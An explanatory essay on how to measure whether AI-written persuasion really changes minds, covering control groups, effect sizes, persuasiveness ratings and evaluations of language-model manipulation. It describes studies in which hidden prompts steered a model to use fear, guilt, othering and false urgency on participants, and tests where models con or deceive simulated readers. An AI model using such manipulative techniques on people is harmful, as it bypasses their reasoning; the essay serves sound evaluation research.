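# Testing whether AI-written persuasion changes minds

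## What it means to say that a text changed someone's mind

Persuasion is the deliberate attempt to change a person's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour. Researchers have studied persuasion between people for decades. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, they have also studied persuasion by language models, through campaign messages, health advice, advertisements and live conversation. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, collects experiments in which machine-written text usually persuaded people about as well as human writing did, and sometimes better. AI developers now test their models for persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), describes the methods behind the manipulation results that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 3 Pro model.

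Such tests have to distinguish writing that persuades from writing that only looks persuasive. Suppose a model writes two messages in favour of a congestion charge, a fee for driving into a city's busiest streets. Message A opens with a child who has asthma, cites two studies, answers the obvious objection and ends with an appeal to civic pride. Message B is four flat sentences about how many minutes the charge would cut from a bus journey and where the money would go. Most people who saw both would call A more persuasive. Yet reading A might leave support for the charge one point higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, than it would otherwise have been, while reading B leaves it four points higher. Neither a closer reading of the messages nor asking readers which one they found convincing would reveal those effects.

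### From text to action

Several things have to happen between a model's output and a changed vote, and any of them can fail.

| Link | What has to happen | What can observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Model to text | The model writes a message | Content measures |
| Text to exposure | The message reaches a person | Delivery and viewing records |
| Exposure to attention | The person reads and understands it | Reading times, comprehension questions |
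| Attention to opinion | The person's view differs from what it would have been | Opinion questions, with a comparison group |
| Opinion to action | The person signs, donates or votes differently | Records of what people did, with a comparison group |

Psychologists have long distinguished receiving a message (attending to it and understanding it) from yielding to it. Chaiken (1980) described this distinction as part of a research tradition that she traced to William McGuire. A reader can understand every word of message A and not yield at all. Losses also compound from one step of this chain to the next. If one in five recipients of message B reads it, and only those readers move, by four points each on average, the average change across all recipients is 0.8 points.

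A content measure is any score computed from the text itself, such as a count of rhetorical techniques, a readability index or a grade for argument quality. It covers only the top row of the table. One example is propensity, which is how often a model uses a given persuasive or manipulative technique. Akbulut and colleagues measured propensity separately from changes in people's beliefs and behaviour, and found that it did not consistently predict those changes.

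Perceived persuasiveness, or how persuasive readers say a message is, is still a judgement about the text, although it seems closer to measuring a change of mind because a person has at least read the message. Noels and colleagues point out that a reader can rate a message as very persuasive and keep exactly the same opinion. Much of the literature on language models and persuasion measures people's perceptions, as *I understand your perspective* (2026) notes. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats perceived persuasiveness and attitude change as separate outcomes because, in experiments it cites on charitable giving, an AI agent's conversational style changed people's trust and empathy without a consistent change in donations.

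Coppock (2021), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, argues from many randomised experiments that people shift slightly towards a message's position whether or not they like the message. In Coppock's view, theorists who expect hostile audiences to hold more firmly to their views have mistaken dislike of a message for resistance to it. A team that discarded every draft its test readers disliked could therefore discard some that persuade.

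None of this shows whether the influence is legitimate. Akbulut and colleagues treat manipulation as persuasion that bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts, whereas rational persuasion offers reasons and evidence that the person can examine. Either could produce a four-point shift, so the size of the shift alone doesn't show which occurred.

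### What would have happened otherwise

The persuasive effect of a message is the difference between people's opinions or actions after it and what those would have been without it. The second half of that definition causes all the trouble. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, wrote the effect on one person, *u*, as

Y<sub>t</sub>(u) − Y<sub>c</sub>(u)

where Y<sub>t</sub>(u) is the answer the person would give after the treatment (here, reading the message) and Y<sub>c</sub>(u) is the answer the same person would give under the control condition (not reading it). Say a reader of message B puts her support at 58, and would have put it at 55 had she never seen the message. The effect on her is three points. Nobody can observe it, because she either read the message or she did not, and the 55 never occurs. Holland called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

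One way around this is to ask her before and after she reads the message, and use her earlier answer in place of the one she would have given later without it. Holland pointed out that this assumes her answer without the message would be the same whenever she was asked, and that being asked the first time doesn't affect her later answer. Both assumptions hold well enough for a light switch, so few people would want a control group before concluding that flicking the switch lit a dark room.

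Opinions about congestion charges can change a lot within a few years. Stockholm introduced a charge as a trial in January 2006, and Eliasson (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, traced public opinion through six surveys between 2004 and 2011. Attitudes grew more hostile between the decision to hold the trial and its start, when about two-thirds of people were against the charge. Then traffic fell and opinion turned. In a referendum that September, 53% voted to keep the charge, and support had reached around 70% by 2011. If someone had launched a campaign of AI-written messages when the trial began, before-and-after surveys would have made it look highly effective. If the same messages had gone out a year earlier, they would have seemed to increase opposition.

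Asking people whether they have changed their minds is no better. Eliasson compared the change respondents reported in their own views with the change between surveys, and found that respondents had missed more than half of the real change. Each survey drew a new sample, so the surveys track the public rather than particular individuals, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to sampling.

A change in a poll's wording can look like a change of mind. Siena Research Institute's *Siena College New York State Poll* (2025) found in March, two months into New York City's new toll, that 42% of city voters wanted it to remain and 35% wanted it gone. In Siena's poll the previous December, according to the trade outlet SupplyChainBrain, 32% of city residents supported the toll and 56% opposed it. Support was ten points higher in March, but the question had also changed. According to a Siena pollster's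 description to the local news channel NY1 (2025), the December poll asked whether voters supported Governor Hochul "re-instituting" a $9 toll plan, while the March poll asked whether the toll should stay or go. A Quinnipiac University poll from the same month found 54% of city residents opposed. Some of the ten-point difference may reflect changed minds and some may reflect the new wording, but the polls alone cannot show how much of each.

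An online experiment avoids the Stockholm problem because it takes about ten minutes, and a city doesn't change much in that time. The other assumption is still doubtful. People who have just given a number may stick to it to be consistent, or may guess what the researchers hope to see and give it to them. Simply thinking about traffic for a while could also change some people's answers.

Holland's other solution is to estimate an average effect rather than an individual one. The average treatment effect is the mean answer if everyone read the message, minus the mean answer if nobody did. We can estimate the first mean from people who read the message and the second from people who didn't, provided the two groups are alike in every other respect that matters, which they usually are not. Suppose a city posts message B on its website, and the people who click on it would have averaged 60 on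 the support scale without reading it, while those who ignore it average 45. The message adds four points, so its readers average 64. The gap between readers and non-readers is 19 points, of which 15 existed before anyone read the message.

Random assignment deals with those 15 points. If a computer chooses at random who reads the message, enthusiasts, opponents and people who never think about traffic end up in both groups in about equal proportions, and so do traits that no one thought to measure. Both groups also experience the same events in the city during the study and answer the same questions. The people who don't get the message are the control group, and their answers show what would have happened without it. The groups can still differ slightly by chance, but that difference shrinks as the groups get larger, and researchers can estimate its likely size.

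An experiment by Goldstein and colleagues, described by Noels and colleagues, shows why a control group matters. Some people read a propaganda article by GPT-3, an early language model, and 43.5% of them then agreed with its thesis. Although this was fewer than half, the article raised agreement by about 19 percentage points, since only 24.4% of people who had read no article agreed. Human-written propaganda brought agreement to 47.4%, an effect of 23 points.

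### Units and uncertainty

The difference between two percentages is measured in percentage points. A rise from 24.4% to 43.5% is 19.1 percentage points, which is the same change as a 78% increase. In many studies, people give their position on a scale instead of answering yes or no. On a support scale from 0 to 100, 0 means complete opposition, 50 a neutral view and 100 complete support. An average rise of four points on that scale could mean that everyone moved up by four points, or that one person in five moved up by twenty and the rest did not move. It does not mean that 4% more people support the policy. Holland warned that when effects vary widely from person to person, we may learn little about any particular person from the average.

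Studies use different scales, which makes raw points hard to compare. Researchers usually address this by dividing the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread around their average. If the standard deviation is 28, a four-point effect is 4 ÷ 28, or 0.14 standard deviations. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled studies in units like these to compare models with human persuaders across different designs. As a benchmark, Coppock puts the usual effect of an opinion article or a video advertisement at about five percentage points, or a tenth of a standard deviation.

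Every estimate is also uncertain because chance determines who ends up in which group. Researchers usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true effect in 95 of every 100 repetitions of the study. Coppock and two colleagues tested a newspaper article by Senator Rand Paul that argued for a flat tax, measuring support on a scale from 1 to 7. Among Democrats in an online sample, the article raised support by 0.54, with an interval of roughly 0.25 to 0.83. Among Democrats in a smaller sample of policy professionals, the estimate was 0.29, with an interval of about −0.10 to 0.68. That interval includes zero, so the data are compatible with no effect, but they are just as compatible with the effect found in the online sample. The result therefore doesn't prove that the professionals were immovable. In a very large study,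 the interval can exclude zero even when the effect is too small to matter, and readers may mistake such an effect for an important one.

In a hypothetical test, a city is considering a congestion charge, and a model writes messages supporting it. Participants rate their support from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each of them to read either a message or nothing about the charge, and all of them rate their support again. The ratings have a standard deviation of 28. The correlation between the first and second ratings is 0.8, where 0 means the first rating doesn't help predict the second and 1 means it predicts the second perfectly.

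Suppose an experiment puts 1,000 people in each of three groups, which get message A, message B or no message, and the estimated effects equal the true ones, one point for A and four for B. If we compare only the final answers, the margin of error on each effect is about 2.5 points either way (1.96 × 28 × √(2/1,000)). The interval runs from −1.5 to 3.5 for A and from 1.5 to 6.5 for B.

The earlier answers make the estimates more precise, though they can't replace the control group. Most of the spread in people's final answers comes from differences in where they started. With a correlation of 0.8, allowing for each person's first answer cuts the unexplained spread from 28 points to 16.8 (28 × √(1 − 0.8²)), and the margin of error falls to about 1.5. Message B's effect then lies between 2.5 and 5.5 points. Message A's lies between −0.5 and 2.5, so even with 2,000 people in the comparison,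 the better-written message might have done nothing.

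## What technique counts and persuasiveness ratings show

Common content measures don't measure what the congestion-charge experiment does, which is whether a message changes minds. A team with hundreds of drafts still has good reason to want a substitute, because the experiment needs 3,000 participants, while scoring messages A and B needs only a computer or a handful of readers.

Technique detection shows whether a text uses particular devices, and how often. In message A, a person or a classifier would mark the child with asthma as an emotional appeal. Linguistic features describe the wording, such as sentence length, the share of emotional words or the presence of a story. An argument-quality score records how well a judge, often a language model, thinks the text supports its conclusion. Human ratings record what readers think of the message. Message A would probably score best on everything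 except readability.

Rating scales measure quite different things. *Can I Influence You?*, which develops a new scale, lists the items in earlier ones. For some items, people rate whether a system would "influence me" or "be convincing", and for others, whether its content is accurate or whether they enjoy using it. Baig (2021) divides the scales used for health messages into message perceptions and effects perceptions. A reader reports a message perception when she calls message A clear and gripping, and an effects perception when she says it makes her want to support the charge. The effects perception is closer to the outcome, but it is still her own guess.

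Scores built from linguistic features are limited by how little those features affect persuasion. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices writers face, such as whether to tell a story, whether to stress gains or losses, and whether to mention the other side. On average, the choice made little difference. An earlier review they cite collected 206 effect sizes and found a median correlation of 0.11, equivalent to about 1% of the variation in outcomes.

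### Counting manipulative techniques

Akbulut and colleagues compared technique counts with what people later believed and did. Their nine studies covered public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants (3,590 in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India). Participants gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after spending some time with one side of the argument.

About a third of the participants chatted with Gemini 3 Pro under "explicit steering", in which hidden instructions gave the model a side to promote and told it to use specific manipulative techniques. Another third chatted with the model under "non-explicit steering". It had the same kind of hidden aim, but it was not told to manipulate, and it was told not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. The remaining participants had no contact with AI and turned over cards with one-sided arguments on them.

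In the policy studies, people gave their views on proposals such as letting the police use live facial recognition. In the finance studies, they divided a hypothetical sum, $1,000 in the American version, between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they chose between two supplements, one of which was more effective but more likely to cause side effects. Everyone then had two chances to act. Policy participants could sign a petition and give part of a bonus payment to a campaign group. Finance participants could ask to consult an adviser and stake a bonus on their chosen funds. Health participants could consult an adviser and give up part of a bonus for a trial of the supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious.

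This design rests on a distinction between process harm and outcome harm. Process harm is the wrong done to a person by trying to manipulate her, whether or not the attempt works. Outcome harm occurs when the attempt succeeds and her new belief or action is bad for her. Akbulut and colleagues used propensity as a proxy for process harm and efficacy as a proxy for outcome harm. They measured efficacy as how much more often people changed their beliefs or acted after talking to the model than after reading the cards. Efficacy is a loose proxy because it counts people the model persuaded with good arguments as well as people it manipulated.

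A language model measured propensity by searching the policy conversations for eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, "othering and maligning" (setting an out-group up for blame), doubt about one's surroundings, doubt about one's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of the tested model's responses under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Fear, othering and guilt were the most common.

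The table gives the share of participants who showed each outcome, calculated from the study's counts. A belief counts as strengthened if someone who started neutral or on the model's side moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. It counts as flipped if someone who started on the other side crossed the midpoint.

| Outcome | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
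|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: sought advice | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
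| Health: belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: sought advice | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Akbulut and colleagues report odds ratios, which are easy to misread as ratios of percentages. Among people who began on the other side of a policy question, 232 flipped under non-explicit steering and 276 did not, so the odds of flipping were 0.84. With the cards, 174 flipped and 379 did not, so the odds were 0.46. The odds ratio is therefore 1.83, but the share of people who flipped was 45% higher under steering, at 45.7% compared with 31.5% with the cards, a difference of 14.2 percentage points.

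In the policy studies, the explicitly steered model used manipulative cues more than three times as often as the other version, yet none of the four outcomes differed significantly between them. This doesn't show that the extra manipulation had no effect. The gap in flipped beliefs was about 3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6, so the true difference could be anywhere from about 3 points against explicit steering to about 9 points in its favour. Still, anyone forecasting the outcomes from the cue counts would have expected a much wider gap.

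Explicit steering did better on three of the eight finance and health outcomes: it strengthened more beliefs in both domains and flipped more in health. The cues may not explain these results. The cue counts cover only the policy conversations, where the researchers had checked the judge's accuracy, so the difference in cue rates in finance and health is unknown. The prompts also differed in more than manipulation, since only one told the model not to deceive.

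On health topics, people who talked to the non-explicitly steered model were less likely to strengthen their belief than people who read the cards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that built-in safeguards may have made the model's conversation duller on those topics, and participants rated it as more repetitive there. The health cards, written as focus-group reviews, were also unusually persuasive. They strengthened 58% of beliefs, compared with 17% for the finance cards, so the model had much less room to improve on them.

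Individual cues were not consistently associated with success either. People were less likely to shift toward the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt. They were more likely to change their beliefs where it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on sources around the person. These are correlations within conversations, not corrected for the number of cues and outcomes tested, and causation could run the other way, since a model may appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting. Errors in detecting the cues would also hide part of any real link.

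Results also differed by country. India's results differed significantly from the UK's or the US's in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US differed from each other in only 5 of 12. In policy and health, Indian participants were more willing to sign up or pay, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that developers should test a model in each country where people will use it. That seems sensible, but these comparisons pool the experimental conditions, and the Indian studies used different policies and funds. The comparisons therefore show that people in India responded differently to the studies as a whole, but not whether the model's advantage over the cards was larger or smaller there.

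Participants also rated the chatbot's helpfulness on a five-point scale, and the averages were about 4.2 in policy, 4.0 in finance and 2.9 in health. Effects were also smallest in health, but the largest gains over the cards were in finance rather than policy. Three domains with three different sets of cards are too few to settle how well ratings track effects, which health campaigners have long debated.

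### Ratings and the ranking of messages

Campaigners with several drafts of an anti-smoking advertisement often ask people from the target audience to rate them, then broadcast the highest-rated one. In a 2018 review, O'Keefe checked how often this works. Among 151 pairs of messages with both ratings and measured effects, the higher-rated message was more effective in 58% of pairs, which O'Keefe reported as not significantly different from chance. If we treat the pairs as independent, the margin of error is about 8 points, so the true success rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 66%.

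That result surprised people because a well-known meta-analysis seemed to have settled the question. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* (Dillard, Weber and Vail, 2007) combined 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between ratings and attitudes, after adjusting upwards for the unreliability of the measures. It concluded that ratings had proved useful for choosing messages.

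O'Keefe objects that 0.41 is a correlation across people, meaning that readers who rate a message highly tend to agree with it more. A campaigner needs a message-level correlation, which treats each message as one data point and measures whether higher-rated messages have larger effects. O'Keefe invented scores for three messages, each read by four people, to show how much the two correlations can differ.

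| Message | Each reader's rating and opinion | Average rating | Average opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (52, 48), (62, 58), (72, 68), (82, 78) | 67 | 63 |
| 2 | (50, 50), (60, 60), (70, 70), (80, 80) | 65 | 65 |
| 3 | (78, 82), (68, 72), (58, 62), (48, 52) | 63 | 67 |

Across the twelve readers, the correlation between rating and opinion is 0.96. Across the three messages, it is −1. Readers differ from one another by as much as 34 points, while each reader's two scores are never more than four points apart, so differences between readers dominate the first correlation. The averages for the messages differ by four points at most, and the highest-rated message happens to have left its readers with the lowest average opinion.

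Invented numbers show only that such a reversal is possible. For real messages, O'Keefe found an average message-level correlation of −0.05 across 35 studies, which is effectively zero. O'Keefe (2024), in *Message-level Claims Require Message-level Data Analyses*, calls the mistaken inference an atomistic fallacy, drawing conclusions about groups from correlations between individuals. O'Keefe had made the same mistake in the 2018 review. Simchon and colleagues made it more recently in a study of AI-generated microtargeting, when they justified their use of ratings with a meta-analysis that linked ratings with attitudes and intentions.

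O'Keefe suggests that ratings and opinions go together in individuals, even though ratings are a poor guide to which message works better, because ratings partly reflect who was already ready to change. A smoker who has set a date to quit finds anti-smoking advertisements convincing, while a committed smoker finds them stupid. If only the first has quit six months later, their ratings will match the outcomes even if the advertisements influenced neither of them. Several studies fit this account. Non-smokers tend to rate anti-smoking messages more highly than smokers do, and in one study people who had taken an HIV test in the past year gave higher ratings to messages that recommended testing. In the congestion-charge test, a bus commuter might praise both messages and a van driver might dislike both, which would not help us choose between the messages.

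Noar and colleagues offer one defence of ratings. They pooled six studies that followed people over time after they saw tobacco education messages. Ratings predicted intentions to quit (a correlation of 0.26) and quitting behaviour (0.20). Following people over time is better than asking everything at once, but these are still correlations across people, and smokers who were about to quit anyway would produce them.

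Cappella, another critic of O'Keefe's review, defended ratings as reliable, valid and efficient. In an article for general readers, Bigsby, Seitz and Cappella point out that persuasive messages can shift smokers' intentions beyond what their earlier desire to quit would predict. This answers part of the point about readiness, but it doesn't help in choosing between advertisements. In a 2013 study by the same three researchers, each participant saw four advertisements from a pool of 100 before stating an intention, so nobody could tell which of the four had influenced it.

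Davis and Duke (2018), in *Evidence of the real-world effectiveness of public health media campaigns*, argued that the success of actual campaigns further supports using ratings to plan them. But a successful campaign shows only that the chosen advertisements worked. The rejected ones were never broadcast, and they might have worked just as well or better.

*Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* (2007), a second paper by Dillard from the same year, used five data sets to argue that judging a message effective precedes persuasion and helps cause it. Even if that is right, a message could also persuade in ways that don't affect its rating. If messages differ in how much they persuade in those ways, ranking them by rating can still give a different order from ranking them by effect.

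The strongest evidence on the defenders' side comes from a randomised trial. Ma, Gottfredson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the longitudinal relationship between perceived and actual message effectiveness*, assigned 1,514 American adolescents to watch either anti-vaping advertisements from the Real Cost campaign or control videos over three weeks. The advertisements received higher ratings than the control videos at the first visit and left viewers less susceptible to vaping at the last. In the statistical analysis, effects perceptions accounted for all of the advertisements' impact, while message perceptions accounted for only some of it. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, which measured persuasiveness by asking readers to rate advertisements, cites this trial against the critics.

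The trial does show ratings and effects moving together in a randomised comparison. But it compared a campaign with control videos, whereas a campaigner has to choose between anti-vaping advertisements. Ratings that can detect the first, larger difference may be too coarse to detect the second. They may well weed out a hopeless draft, but going by O'Keefe's figures, they are little help once every draft is competent, as is usual when a capable language model has written them all. The results do give teams that must use ratings some reason to prefer effects perceptions.

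Baig defends ratings as a cheap way to sift many candidate messages when there are no data on behaviour, but acknowledges that researchers know little about how ratings relate to behaviour. A team without behavioural data can still run a randomised experiment on people's opinions. O'Keefe (2021), in *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, compared results within 317 studies of 22 kinds of message variation and found that the relative effectiveness of messages was strikingly similar for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Asking each reader "do you support the charge?" takes no longer than asking "was this convincing?". The experiment needs more readers than ratings do, but it measures whether a message changes opinions.

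Professional judgement is also a poor substitute for testing. Broockman and colleagues found in 2024 that political practitioners are bad at predicting which messages will work.

### Texts that look different and work equally well

Readers can notice differences between two sets of messages that have much the same effect. *LLM-Generated Messages Can Persuade Humans on Policy Issues*, by Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, reports three experiments with 4,829 participants in total. Some participants read a case for a policy, such as a carbon tax or a ban on assault weapons, written either by a language model or by a member of the public. A control group read a neutral message. According to Stanford Report's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion*, readers did not know who had written the messages.

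The model's messages moved opinion about as far as the human ones, but readers described the authors differently. Readers who found the model's messages persuasive tended to think the author used facts, evidence and logical reasoning in a dispassionate voice. Those who found the human messages persuasive tended to see the author as unique and original, and Stanford Report adds that readers pointed to stories and personal experience.

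The model's messages would probably have scored higher on a count of facts and citations, and the human writers' messages on a count of personal stories. Neither count would have predicted that the two would be about equally persuasive. Readers' explanations of why they found a message persuasive are also weak evidence about causes, because readers may have credited whatever stood out. Adding more facts to a human-written message might not have made it more persuasive. To find out whether a feature matters, researchers have to vary it across many messages.

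The effects were small and, according to Stanford Report, largest among people who already supported the policy. A content measure could not have revealed this difference, because supporters and opponents read the same words.

### Questions about the text itself

A developer can answer some questions from the text alone. If a company forbids its model to use false urgency, a false statement that an offer ends tonight breaks the rule even if every reader ignores it. The developer only has to detect the technique, which doesn't require a control group. The developer can also check accuracy before anyone reads the messages, by comparing message B's figure for the bus journey with the city's traffic forecast and confirming that message A's two studies exist and support the claims made about them. Accuracy needs a separate check because a false claim may still persuade readers.

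Akbulut and colleagues, for example, found cues in 8.8% of responses under non-explicit steering. Because this is a rate per response, it understates how many people encounter a cue. If each response independently had an 8.8% chance of containing a cue, 37% of five-response conversations would contain at least one (1 − 0.912⁵). The real share is probably lower because cues are likely to cluster in particular conversations. Developers should still report the figure per conversation as well as per response.

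The reliability of these counts depends on how accurately the judge detects each technique. On clear examples labelled by academic experts, the judge in that study was right 94.8% of the time. On a harder set of responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it agreed with two human labellers only 57.3% of the time. The human labels were not clearly a better standard, since on a small sample, agreement between domain experts and lay labellers was slightly below chance, and agreement between the experts and the judge was only a little above chance. Whether a sentence exaggerates a danger or merely describes it is often a matter of opinion, so small differences in propensity between two models may mean very little.

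Propensity also depends on whether the model is talking to a person or to another model. When the researchers generated further policy dialogues with a language model playing the participant, cues appeared in 64.5% of responses under explicit steering and 22.3% under non-explicit steering, more than double the rates with real people. When the tested model was instructed only to help the simulated participant decide, the rate was 1.9%, so false alarms can explain only a little of the 22.3%. Simulated conversations let developers test prompts that would be too hostile to use with human participants, but the resulting rates are poor estimates of how often the public will encounter these cues.

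The strongest argument for counting techniques is process harm, meaning harm done by the attempt to manipulate, whether or not it succeeds. If a chatbot uses fear or shame to pressure someone into agreeing, that person has a complaint even if their opinion doesn't change, and an experiment that measured only opinion would miss this harm. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act is narrower, prohibiting manipulative techniques only where they cause significant harm or are likely to. Researchers cannot ethically inflict significant harm on participants to test whether a model would cause it, but they can record, before release, how often it uses manipulative techniques.

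## Whether language models can stand in for human readers

When developers cannot ethically expose people to harmful manipulation, they can test it on another language model. *LLM Persuasiveness Evaluation*, a 2026 review of 30 fully automated tests of persuasion, also cites low cost and speed as advantages. A model can score hundreds of drafts in an afternoon and score them again whenever the developer changes something.

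A model can either judge a message or play someone who reads it. For a model judge, a developer writes a prompt containing the message and a scoring rule, such as a scale from 1 (not persuasive) to 5 (very persuasive), and a program extracts the number from the reply. Many developers instead give the judge two messages and ask which is more persuasive. Judges can favour whichever text comes first, so careful developers run each pair in both orders and count how often each message wins. Both methods predict how persuasive people would say a message is. O'Keefe found that such ratings are a poor guide to a message's actual effects, so even a judge that reproduced them perfectly would be an equally poor guide.

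A simulated reader comes closer to an experiment. The developer describes a person in a prompt, perhaps a 45-year-old van driver, and asks how strongly that person supports the charge, from 0 to 100. In the next prompt, the developer adds message B, or a conversation with the model under test, and repeats the question. The score is the second answer minus the first. A more careful version simulates hundreds of people and includes a control group whose prompts contain no message. Some tests record an action instead of an opinion. In OpenAI's game MakeMePay, the model under test plays a con artist, and the score is how much of an imaginary $100 the simulated target hands over.

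### Nine tests of the same fifteen models

If these tests all measured general persuasiveness, they would rank models in broadly the same order. For *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published tests on the same fifteen models. They adapted the tests so that GPT-4.1 mini played every simulated reader and GPT-4o did all the judging. They also measured each model's general ability with two standard benchmarks, one of knowledge and reasoning and one of following instructions. The last column of the table shows how closely each test's ranking of the models followed that ability.

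| Test | The model's task | Source of the score | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Argue for a claim on a social or political issue | Simulated reader's opinion, before and after | 0.90 |
| Rationale | Justify choosing one argument over another | Model judge | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | Persuade someone to eat less meat | Simulated reader's intentions, before and after | 0.63 |
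| Rewrite Text | Make a text more persuasive | Small model trained on human judgements | 0.58 |
| MakeMeSay | Trick another model into saying a codeword | Word detection and a model judge | 0.58 |
| Benign Request | Overcome resistance to a harmless request | Model judge | 0.50 |
| MakeMePay | Con another model out of money | Dollars handed over | −0.04 |
| False Claim | Argue that a falsehood is true | Simulated reader's answer to a question | −0.57 |
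| Mislead Debate | Argue for a wrong answer in a three-way debate | The other two models' final answers | Left out as unreliable |

Dementaviciute and colleagues compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and −1 when they put them in reverse order. The average across the eight reliable tests was 0.25. Seven models came first on at least one of the nine tests. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another.

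Noise explains little of the low agreement. When the researchers split each test's items in half, the two halves gave similar results (correlations of 0.82 to 0.99 for the eight reliable tests). Correcting for the remaining noise raised the average agreement only to 0.29.

Most of the agreement came from the smallest models, which ranked near the bottom on most tests. Among the five frontier models, the average correlation was 0.00, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.19. Five models is a very small sample, and a different five might have produced more agreement. But regulators worry most about these models, and the choice of test could largely determine which of them looks most dangerous.

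Some of the agreement between tests reflects the models' ability rather than their persuasiveness. The models' ranking on Subjective Opinion was closer to their rankings on the ability benchmarks than to those on any other persuasion test, and controlling for ability cut the average correlation between tests from 0.25 to 0.15. Dementaviciute and colleagues cite a similar result from a large experiment on people, in which larger models' advantage mostly disappeared once the researchers accounted for basics such as staying on topic.

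Results from the five tests of rational persuasion agreed moderately with one another (0.56), while those from the three reliable tests of manipulation, MakeMeSay, MakeMePay and False Claim, hardly agreed at all (0.03). With so few tests, the difference could be chance, but refusals are also a plausible explanation.

### Unwilling or unable

Dementaviciute and colleagues scored each refusal to manipulate as zero, the same as an attempt that had no effect. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay. Leaving out refused and empty attempts raised the average agreement between the tests from 0.25 to 0.34.

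In False Claim, the model receives a factual question and a wrong answer, and has to write a paragraph of misleading evidence for that answer. A simulated reader then reads the paragraph and answers the question, and the score is the share of responses that repeat the wrong answer. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but 64% of its paragraphs corrected the false claim instead of supporting it. Across the fifteen models, the share of paragraphs that either refused the task or corrected the claim ranged from 12% to 84%, and the models with the highest shares scored lowest.

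When GPT-5.6 Sol did argue for the falsehood, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the models. If a paragraph correcting the claim never misleads the reader, a model's overall score is the share of its paragraphs that argue for the falsehood multiplied by the success rate of those paragraphs. GPT-5.6 Sol argued for it 36% of the time, so it would score 0.36 × 0.91, or about 33%. A model that declined only 12% of the time and had the median success rate would score 0.88 × 0.63, or about 55%. That model would appear much better at deceiving readers, even though it succeeds less often when it tries.

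Counting only genuine attempts also raised False Claim's average correlation with the other tests from −0.26 to 0.38. However, this correction could inflate a model's success rate if the model argues for plausible falsehoods and declines absurd ones. Comparing models only on claims that they all argued for would be fairer.

The combined score describes what users will get from the released model if they simply ask for manipulation, while users who get around the safeguards will get something closer to the 91%. Developers can measure the model's ability to manipulate directly by testing it before its final safety training, which outside researchers usually cannot do. Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend reporting refusals, including indirect ones, separately from the success rate.

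### Simulated readers and real ones

All of these scores describe how models affect other models. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compared models' reactions with those of people on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster whose view changes awards the successful reply a "delta". The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one won a delta. The researchers told eight models to play the poster, gave them one reply at a time, and asked whether it had changed their view.

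Half of the replies had won a delta, so a model that guessed would be right half the time, however often it guessed yes. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds that chance level, as a share of the most it could exceed it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The best model, GPT-5.5, matched the posters on about 59% of replies, for a kappa of (0.589 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5, or 0.178. The worst, GPT-4o mini, matched on about 54%, for a kappa of 0.079.

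The models agreed with one another more than with people. Kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.190 to 0.548, and even the lowest of these values was slightly higher than any model's kappa with the posters. This limits the value of using a panel of models, because averaging their answers cancels the errors each makes independently but leaves the errors they share.

The number of simulated readers who changed their minds also depended heavily on the prompt. Going by the published error rates, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of the replies when it played the poster, but only about 20% when it was asked to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer. All eight models were harder to persuade with the observer prompt.

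People and models responded to some of the same features, such as longer replies and links to evidence. But people were more often persuaded by replies that brought in material missing from the original post, whereas models favoured replies that stayed close to the post's vocabulary. Replies that relied on emotion alone persuaded 42% of the posters and, on average, 24% of the simulated ones. There were only about 60 such replies, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but a simulated reader could well undervalue an emotional appeal like the child with asthma in message A.

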